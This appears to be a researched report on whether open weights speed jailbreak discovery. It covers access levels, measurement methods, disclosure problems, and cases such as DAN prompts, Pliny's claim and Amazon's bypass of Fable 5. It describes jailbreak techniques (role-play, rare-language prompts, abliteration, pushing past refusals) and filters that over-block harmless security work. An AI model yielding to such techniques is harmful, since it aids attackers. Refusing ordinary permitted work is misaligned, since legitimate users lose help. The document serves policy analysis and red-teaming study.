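# Jailbreak discovery on closed and open-weight AI models: did access to the weights add findings?

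## What is being compared, and why is a baseline needed?

A large language model produces text by passing an input through billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Developers try to keep their models from helping with certain things, such as weapons or computer break-ins. A jailbreak is an input technique that gets a model to help anyway. Academics, hobbyists, security firms and the developers' own staff all search for jailbreaks, partly so that developers can block them.

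Some developers publish their models' weights and others keep them private. Supporters of publication argue that it lets more people look for failures, so more are found. But outsiders also find failures in models whose weights are private, so publication deserves credit only for failures that would not have been found without it.

### Models and their safeguards

Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini 3, only through the developer's app or its API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) classes Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 as open-weight. All three come without their training data or training code. A few developers,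 such as the research institute Ai2 with its OLMo series, publish those as well.

Refusal training alters the weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Outside safeguards are separate from the model. A typical one is a classifier that reads each answer and blocks harmful ones before the user sees them. A company that serves a model from its own computers can use both. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusal training because, as Zingg and colleagues point out, nobody can enforce an output filter on a copy that runs on another person's hardware.

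Refusal training is also easy to remove. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, for "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed a model's refusals, returns more than 8,000 models. An attack on a closed product may have to get past filters as well as refusal training, while a downloaded model has only the training. If the closed product takes longer to break, the filters may be the whole reason.

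### Jailbreaks and levels of access

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, such as a rewording that gets a chatbot to draft a fake bank notice but has no effect on any other request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. For example, an attacker might use the same framing to ask many different questions about chemical weapons and get answers to most of them. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so the term may mean different things in two studies that both report a universal jailbreak.

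Testers also differ in how much of the model they can reach.

| Access | What the tester can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | A tester types requests into a chat app and notes which ones the model answers. |
| Grey-box | Extra API functions, such as token probabilities, prefilling or fine-tuning, without the weights | A tester reads the probability of each possible next word and sees that one phrasing brings the model closer to complying than another. |
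| White-box | Weights, gradients and internal activations | A researcher calculates which change to an input would most raise the chance of a compliant answer. |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Prefilling means writing the opening of the model's answer and letting the model continue it. Fine-tuning is further training on the user's own examples. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. Gradients measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

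Papers define grey-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes a limited view of internal activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the logs, system prompts and tool records that a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model. Those records help an investigator after an incident, but they give a jailbreaker no new way to act on the model, so the definition in the table is the useful one here.

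An access level describes what a tester uses, whether the model is closed or open-weight. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose only to prompt it, and many people do. White-box access is also possible without publishing the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe APIs through which outside evaluators could use some white-box tools while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. At present, most third-party evaluations rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Time is also short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

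### The many-eyes argument

The argument for publication as a safety measure comes from software. Raymond (1997) put it this way in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His longer version was that with enough testers and co-developers "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". Raymond named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Torvalds had disagreed with an earlier wording, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

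Raymond gave two reasons why the law should hold. The first is that each additional user puts the program through different uses, so more bugs surface. He took this point from the software engineer Fred Brooks, who had made it about widely used programs in general, whether or not their source was public. The second is that users who cannot read the code tend to report surface symptoms and leave out what a developer needs to reproduce the bug, whereas a tester who can read it may point to the faulty line. The first reason also applies to closed AI models, since anyone with an API account can be one more user. If access to the weights adds findings, they should therefore come mainly from testers being able to examine the model's internals.

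Even for software, the law has conditions. A Microsoft (2006) blog post said that it is probably true where qualified people inspect all parts of the code to find security problems, and that a closed company with a good quality process likely finds more problems too. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used open-source encryption software, remained in publicly visible code for about two years.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) extended the argument to AI, suggesting that a wider community would catch bugs, biases and safety issues in published models much as it does in published code. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise said that one benefit of openness is that more developers and researchers can examine models and work to fix their vulnerabilities.

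The argument became a lobbying issue in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American systems, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the industry's response to its release. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations issued an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed soon afterwards. PPC Land reported 77 signatories three days after the release, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a web copy of the letter, listed more than 270 by August 3.

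Most of the letter concerns competition and customers' control over their own systems. On safety, the signatories wrote that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams", and that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They added that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The letter contains no example of a flaw found because weights were published. Anyone with an API account can do some of the activities the signatories credit to openness, such as benchmarking and studying a model's behaviour.

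Anthropic did not sign, and on July 27 it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and agreed with the signatories about access and competition. He rejected their assertion that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards", and thought the opposite at least as likely. He also doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders, because he feared that an attacker with a capable model might weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to put in place. He wanted rigorous testing of both open and closed models before release to settle such questions. Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which other companies run open ones.

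Amodei's objections concern safeguards and the balance between attack and defence. He did not address the narrower question of whether outsiders find more flaws, or find them sooner, when they have the weights. Fixing flaws is a separate problem, because no developer can force a fix on copies that people have already downloaded.

Zingg and colleagues make the most direct challenge to the many-eyes argument on discovery. They argue that the comparison with software fails because programmers write code for other people to read, whereas nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights in that way. A reviewer who has the weights still has to build a detector for each flaw that might be there. Yet they also report that white-box attacks are highly effective and can outperform the best black-box ones. Both can be true if weights are hard to read but useful for experiments, which would make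 the many-eyes argument weaker for casual inspection and stronger for specialists with computing power. Zingg and colleagues based their conclusions on a literature review and did not count who found which flaw first.

### The counterfactual

A flaw found in an open-weight model supports publishing weights only if testers without the weights would have missed it or found it later. If testers with the weights take W days to find a flaw and testers without them would have taken B days, publication saves B − W days. When testers without the weights would have found the flaw by ordinary querying, the finding is a duplicate and supports publication only by the time saved, which may be zero. When they would never have found it, B has no finite value and the finding is distinct. An explanation of a failure can also be distinct, even if the failure itself is already well known.

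In an invented case, a student downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a university machine. After about forty attempts in an afternoon, she notices that it refuses a dangerous request in English but answers the same request in a language that was rare in its training data. (Researchers have documented this class of attack many times.) She reports it, and the developer thanks the open-weight community. Her finding is real and useful, but she used only typed inputs and the model's replies. If the developer had kept the weights private and offered the same model through an app, she could have made the same attempts in the same time, so B equals W and publishing the weights saved no time. A filter on the app might have hidden the flaw from her, but it would also have hindered attackers.

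Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If she had also compared the model's activations in the two languages, and found that its internal signal for harmful requests was weaker in the rare one, she would have had an explanation that she could not have confirmed by chatting with the model. If she had needed two million automated queries, more than an API provider would allow or she could afford, access to the weights would count as having sped up the discovery, even though her method was black-box throughout. Charnock and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem, that rate limits can keep evaluators from reaching statistically meaningful results. And if she had needed prefilling, the case would be an argument for offering prefilling through an API, which a developer can do without publishing the weights.

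CBS News reported a real case similar to the invented one. Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an earlier open-weight model from the developer of Kimi K3, by interfering with the instructions that govern how the model responds. The exercise took a week. As CBS News described it, the method did not rely on the weights, so the jailbreak would count as a duplicate, however alarming the model's answers were.

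The many-eyes argument could hold if testers with the weights find the same failures sooner, or if they find failures that querying does not expose. One well-documented case can establish the second, provided that the method could not have worked without gradients or activations. Showing that testers are faster takes many findings, and the result depends on whether one counts days to the first jailbreak, hours of effort or some other unit. A failure that only white-box testing can expose is a reason to give testers white-box access, which a developer might grant to a few dozen outsiders under contract. It would justify publishing the weights only if those few dozen would probably miss it and a larger crowd would catch it.

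Nobody can observe B for a model whose weights are already public. The nearest substitute is the record of closed models, which outsiders had to test without the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box results deserve to be taken seriously as evidence because testers can easily repeat them and they match how the system behaves in practice. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, since sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs and black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and hidden triggers. If they are right, outsiders have missed some of the failures in closed models, and access to the weights could help find them.

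Using closed models as the baseline introduces biases in opposite directions. Filters around a closed product slow attackers down, which biases the comparison toward overstating how much access to the weights speeds up discovery. Popular closed products also attract more users and prize money, which speeds up discovery for reasons unrelated to access and biases the comparison toward understating that effect.

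## How can the speed of discovery be measured?

To compare W with B, the time testers need with and without the weights, researchers need a unit. Days are the easiest to count, because developers announce releases and people who find jailbreaks usually date their reports. But the number of days depends on how many people were searching and how hard they worked. A popular model may be jailbroken on its first evening after thousands of hours of combined effort, while an obscure one may go a month without a jailbreak because nobody tried. Researchers therefore also count working hours, attempts, money and different techniques.

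### Five measures

Suppose a developer releases a model on March 1. Three testers start work on March 11 and get their first harmful answer on March 14, after 60 hours of combined work. They then automate the search and make 5,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed. Every success uses one of two techniques, a fictional framing or a request split into harmless-looking parts. The testers report their results on March 21.

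| Measure | Value here | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time from release to first report | 20 days | Nobody searched for the first ten days, and the testers waited a week before reporting. |
| Expert hours to first success | 60 hours | The testers' skill, their computing power and the techniques they already knew |
| Successes per thousand attempts | 2 | The work of devising the attack, and how harmful the answers were |
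| Estimated cost of an attack | $9,600, at $150 an hour plus $600 in fees | The guesses about wages, and the cost of earlier searches that failed |
| Distinct techniques after merging duplicates | 2 | The effort behind them, and the judgement about which successes are "the same" |

The calendar time before a flaw is found can be a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, was in published code for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm both found it within days of each other (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017).

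Hours are a better measure, but they vary widely from one search to the next. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined a private group's collection of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Once the group had found a flaw, writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, but the fastest took one day and the slowest 955. A single measurement of time to first success could fall anywhere in a range like that.

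Cost puts labour, computing and access fees on one scale, but it is easy to confuse with price. Ablon and Bogart concluded that the price of an exploit mostly reflects its scarcity and usefulness, and labour to a lesser extent. Similarly, the size of a bounty reflects what a developer chose to offer, and a tester may have earned it with an afternoon's work.

The number of jailbreak techniques found depends on what counts as a separate technique. Ten simple techniques can be paired in 45 ways, and a generous count could treat each pair as a separate jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Those jailbreaks combined simple, public techniques, so the figure probably reflects a similar way of counting.

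### What counts as a success

Successes per thousand attempts is similar to the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a compliant answer, but it counts attempts instead of requests. If a model complies with each harmful request once in a hundred tries, a tester gets 10 successes per thousand attempts. A tester who tries each request 50 times, and counts it as answered if any try works, will report an attack success rate of nearly 40% on the same model.

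Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine such mismatches in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that two rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable probabilities. The two studies need the same definition of a harmful answer, the same kinds of request, the same limits on what the attacker may do, and the same way of combining repeated tries. They find that jailbreak studies often make invalid comparisons, which they liken to calling a new medical treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

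Results also depend on the grader, which in some studies is a person, in others a second language model or a program that searches for particular words. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their framework to prompting attacks, because attacks that rely on the weights or on fine-tuning need a different setup. So even a study that met all their conditions would not show how to compare a white-box success rate with a black-box one.

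Filters make success even harder to define. Anthropic says the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 deliberately block some harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin wider than in its previous models. A tester who gets a harmless request past the filter has bypassed a safeguard but obtained nothing dangerous. If a study counted that as a success, Fable 5 could look weaker than a model whose filter blocked less. A wider margin probably also lengthens the search for a dangerous answer, so times to first jailbreak can differ between two closed models for reasons unrelated to access.

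### Crowds and unfinished searches

Having more searchers shortens the calendar time to a first discovery. If one team would need 100 hours on average to break a model, with the same chance of success in every hour, ten such teams working separately and at the same time would get the first success after 10 hours on average. Calendar time falls tenfold, but the teams still spend an average of 100 hours between them. A comparison of hours therefore has to include the time spent by the nine teams that were not first, which people outside those teams usually don't know.

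Publicity makes the numbers more unequal. Vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart that once somebody discloses a flaw, others search the same part of the code and find more. Experienced exploit developers can find a flaw from just a hint about where it is. If jailbreakers behave similarly, one well-known jailbreak will lead to many reports about that model, while a less publicized model with the same weakness gets none. The later finders will also record few hours, because they already know where to look.

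Averaging only the successful teams' times makes discovery look faster than it was, because it leaves out the hours spent by teams that found nothing. Suppose ten teams have up to 20 hours each. Six succeed, after 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 hours, and four give up at 20. The six successful teams took 8 hours on average, but all ten teams together worked 128 hours for six successes, which is about 21 hours per success.

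Ablon and Bogart had a similar problem, since outsiders had not yet found many of the flaws in their data. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. A team that stopped at 20 hours without success is counted as needing more than 20 hours. The 21-hour figure assumes that the chance of success is the same every hour. That assumption fitted the RAND data reasonably well, but it may be too optimistic for jailbreaks because teams are likely to try their best ideas first.

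### Findings that nobody reports

Survival analysis needs a record of each search, and many searches leave none. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give several reasons why people who find jailbreaks keep quiet. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and legal protection for security researchers may not cover it. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer then grades each submission against criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms also require participants to get its consent before disclosing a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

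Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a company's record of a risk could become evidence for a future plaintiff. The one better channel they found was Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which accepts reports from anyone without a non-disclosure agreement but does not pay.

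Their article argues for an independent clearinghouse, drawing on programme terms and personal experience. This evidence explains why findings disappear but doesn't show how many do. For the comparison with open-weight models, the direction of the bias matters more than its size. Non-disclosure agreements keep successful attacks on closed models out of the public record, so closed models look harder to break than they were and access to the weights looks more useful. Findings on open-weight models are missing too. Meta's exclusion leaves people who attack its open-weight Llama models without a reporting route, and many people who strip the refusals from a downloaded model probably never think of it as a finding. Criminals have little reason to report attacks on either kind of model.

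### Why counts need severity

Even a complete list of findings would be misleading if it treated them all as equally important. A jailbreak that gets one lewd joke out of a chatbot would count as much as one that reliably produces working attacks on hospital networks.

In 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). Barton-Cooper and Gleave name Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners, and say it followed the US government's intervention over an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria.

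| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No further than existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | One vulnerability only | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | Once attackers have the technique, how much work remains? | Much work and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
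| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or as good as public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the level, for example when a narrow technique has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a tester who found one CJS-4 jailbreak would have contributed as much as a tester who found 64 at CJS-1.

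A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could have found it then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same answer from a jailbroken model scores zero. By the same logic, a jailbreak of a closed model would become less severe once a freely downloadable model could do the same task.

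The CJS scale rates danger, so it is awkward for judging methods of discovery. A flaw that took a specialist months to find and needed the weights scores zero on discoverability, while a trick that anyone can copy from social media gets the top score. Weighting findings by their CJS level would therefore favour the easy ones, which testers without the weights are most likely to find. A study of whether the weights help would do better to use capability gain and breadth and leave out discoverability. It would also need another scale for chemistry and biology, since this one covers only cyberattacks.

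### Estimating what both groups missed

Comparing the distinct flaws that two groups find is a more direct test. If testers without the weights find 40 flaws in a model, testers with the weights find 30, and 24 flaws are on both lists, the groups have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 distinct flaws. Of these, 16 were found only by the testers without the weights and 6 only by the testers with them.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws exist. The group without weights found 24 of the 30 flaws that the weights group found, or 80%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the group without weights found 80% of the total. It found 40, so the total would be 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Together the two groups found 46 different flaws, so four would remain undiscovered.

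Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. In *The Undiscovered*, the security specialist Geer (2015) proposed using it for software flaws and illustrated it with frogs in a pond. Someone catches and marks 41 frogs, then returns a week later and catches 62, of which 6 are marked. The formula gives an estimate of 424 frogs. Geer recommends a correction that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which lowers the estimate to 377. In the jailbreak example, the correction lowers the estimate only from 50 to 49.8 because the overlap is large.

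The method assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch, but flaws are not all equally easy to find. When some are much easier than others, both groups find the easy ones, so the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. Geer passes on advice from a 1993 study of design reviews to sort the flaws by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each class. Suppose that the 46 known flaws divide as follows.

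| | Found without weights | Found with weights | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 24 | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Hard flaws | 16 | 8 | 2 | 64 |
| All flaws, sorted by difficulty | 40 | 30 | 24 | 88 |
| All flaws, unsorted | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 |

The lists are unchanged, but the estimate of what remains has risen from 4 flaws to 42, all of them hard to find. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared such estimates with known numbers of software defects and found that they tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also attributes underestimates to broken assumptions. The estimate can be too high if the groups specialise, because two groups that look for different things will overlap little even when few flaws remain.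 It is also unreliable if the developer fixes flaws between the two searches, because the second group is then searching a different set of flaws.

More people looking, rather than access to the weights, may explain the 6 flaws that only the weights group found. If there are 50 flaws and all are equally easy to find, a second group without the weights that found 30 of them would, on average, share 24 with the first group and add 6, just as the weights group did. To credit the weights, one would have to show that a second black-box group adds fewer than 6, or that some of the 6 could not have been found by querying.

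### How software security measured rediscovery

Software researchers have measured how often two people find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 serious vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library. They found that two independent parties had reported 340 of these, or 12.7%. The rediscovery rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL.

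Ablon and Bogart got a much lower number from more than 200 exploits that a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. They measured the share of the underlying flaws that outsiders discovered and disclosed over a given period. The median was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams measured different things. Ablon and Bogart considered the private group roughly representative of a sophisticated state, and it may have looked for different flaws, using different methods, than people who report to vendors. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported to the same developer, even when one was Google's own automated testing. The choice of period matters just as much. Ablon and Bogart removed flaws from the collection as they became public and calculated a rate for each interval, but when they treated all 14 years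 as one interval, the overlap rose to 40%.

Herr and colleagues acknowledge these differences but still think the RAND rate is too low. A second party reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months of the first report. Herr and colleagues also point out that the RAND dataset is small and private, so others cannot check it. The yearly rate in the RAND study varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the median.

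Their own rediscovery figures depend on records that developers kept for other purposes. People mostly stop reporting a flaw once a fix is public, which may take only a week for open-source projects, so later rediscoveries go uncounted. OpenSSL's records credit one finder for Heartbleed, although there were two. Deciding which reports were duplicates also took several attempts. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), the slides for a joint talk, gave Chrome a rediscovery rate of 6.2%, against 10.8% after the Harvard team rechecked the records by hand. Rates also varied with severity. The bounty company Bugcrowd told the Harvard team that 16.9% of its most serious flaws and 28.1% of those in the next tier down had more than one finder.

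All four programs in the Harvard data are open source, so the finders could read the same code, yet the records show only one finder for 87% of the flaws. Poor record-keeping explains some of that. But the figure suggests that people with equal access often find different flaws, and that a flaw listed by one group but not another is weak evidence that access made the difference.

The RAND study also bears on the many-eyes argument. Ablon and Bogart estimated that the flaws targeted by exploits stayed out of public view for an average of 6.5 years in open-source programs and 6.9 years in closed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 127 exploits, the uncertainty was several years in each direction, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit from open code, but probably not a large one.

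### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would give groups different levels of access to the same model, with the same filters for every group or none at all, and the developer would leave the model unchanged until the test ended. The groups would work from one list of harmful requests and one threshold for success. Graders would judge the answers, merge duplicates and rate severity without knowing which group had submitted them. Otherwise, a grader who expects white-box attacks to be cleverer may count them as more separate techniques.

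The organisers would assign testers of similar skill to groups at random, start them on the same day and keep the groups from talking to each other. Equal hours would favour whichever group had more computing power, so a fixed budget in dollars seems a fairer measure of equal effort, with each group free to spend it on people, API fees or hardware. At least two groups would work without the weights, because the overlap between their findings shows how many new flaws to expect from extra testers alone. Each group would log all its hours and attempts, and the organisers would publish the logs of the groups that found nothing.

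## How quickly do public jailbreakers and outside researchers break closed models?

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a closed model at the end of November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing "DAN" prompts, short for "Do Anything Now". They asked the chatbot to play a character with no restrictions, and it would then answer questions that it normally refused. Users needed only a chat window to write these prompts, which they collected on sites such as Jailbreak Chat. By early February 2023, CNBC had reported on the trend. Raymond's point that extra users expose extra flaws applied to a closed chatbot almost from its launch.

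Academics soon began to study the prompts and the people who wrote them. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen and colleagues examined jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and tested them on language models. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) compared how well different prompting strategies worked, studied how 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, and presented a prototype program that generated jailbreaks automatically.

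Fixed prompts of the DAN type have since nearly stopped working on the strongest closed models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran an automated test of Anthropic's models that included six ready-made templates, DAN-style role-play among them. Of 46,956 attempts with those templates on Claude Fable 5, 17 produced a harmful answer. Role-play still works better when an attacker writes a new scenario for each request, and a language model can now write these.

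### The first claims against Fable 5

Several groups of outsiders tested Fable 5 within days of its release, so their results can be compared on a single closed model. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, then passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers blocked requests. Anthropic expected the safeguards to last "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

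| Date in 2026 | Who made the claim | The claim | Confirmation by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws | 11 known techniques worked on the first day | None reported |
| June 9–12 | Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker | Fable 5's restrictions no longer held | Anthropic disputed it |
| June 11 | Amazon researchers | Fable 5 found software flaws that it should have declined to look for | Anthropic accepted the bypass but called it minor |
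| June, extended later | Franco | 620 harmful answers across ten categories of harm | Five AI judges, with no large-scale human check |

Pliny is the online name of one of the best-known public jailbreakers. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny announced on X shortly after the release that a method using several AI agents had "liberated" Fable 5, and that the model had produced answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and what appeared to be the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation.

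Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which the company described as a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. It added that overcoming a refusal does not switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. SecurityWeek does not say which model produced the disputed answers, but the automatic switch to Opus 4.8 could explain them. The leaked instructions matter less, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

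Nobody independent settled the dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even established testing organisations normally have this problem, with developers listening to them but contesting the severity of a finding, deciding for themselves when to update their safeguards and not promising to act. Anthropic also defined a true jailbreak more narrowly than most jailbreakers would, requiring it to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. If Pliny's method worked as described, it got past the model's refusal training, which is the only safeguard left on a downloaded model. Pliny's claim may therefore be more useful than a test of the whole product for a comparison with open-weight models.

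Anthropic had also said at launch that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. According to the system card, the public bounty received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took roughly 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds each. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe, and they found two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself had received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic's statement was accurate about universal jailbreaks, but most of the hours behind it went into testing a different model. The statement is also compatible with Pliny's claim, because a person can get a model to keep talking after a refusal without unlocking most of the offensive cyber tasks in a bounty.

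### The Amazon report and the suspension

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud service. On the evening of June 11, Amazon called US officials to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. the government told the company it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, which it did not explain. A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m.

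The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and public access returned the next day.

IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* says it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with officials.

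Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

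Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so anyone could have downloaded it and obtained similar results without using Fable 5. The finding would therefore score close to zero on the capability gain criterion of Anthropic's severity scale. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The comparison measures how dangerous the answers were, but a safeguard still let through something it was supposed to block. The comparison also does not show that Kimi K2.7 had the same flaw, since a model that simply answers the question has not been jailbroken.

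Anthropic recognises minor jailbreaks as well as narrow and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only with requests inside their safety margin, and Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5, including Amazon's, in this category. Complaints from ordinary users support the idea that the classifiers were blocking a lot of harmless work. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quoted an IBM security researcher who said that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post if it was loosely related to cybersecurity.

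Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had asked the questions that defenders of a computer system would ask, and that AI models need to answer them for defenders to keep up with attackers. A person familiar with the deliberations told Axios that the order could act as a licensing system for the whole industry, because other companies would now avoid crossing the White House.

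A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An administration official said that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they had not reached the level of Mythos.

This disagreement is partly about what a bypass shows. Officials considered the most dangerous thing the underlying model could do, whereas Anthropic compared the answers Amazon had obtained. If Amazon's technique could have been extended to harder tasks, it would be little reassurance that Kimi K2.7 matched the first results. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos. The public evidence does not show how far Amazon tried to extend it.

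Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic decided to allow some vulnerability discovery on the later Fable 5.1. Much of what Amazon obtained in June might therefore be allowed on the newer model, so a count of "jailbreaks" can fall when a developer changes its policy.

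### Old techniques and automated attacks

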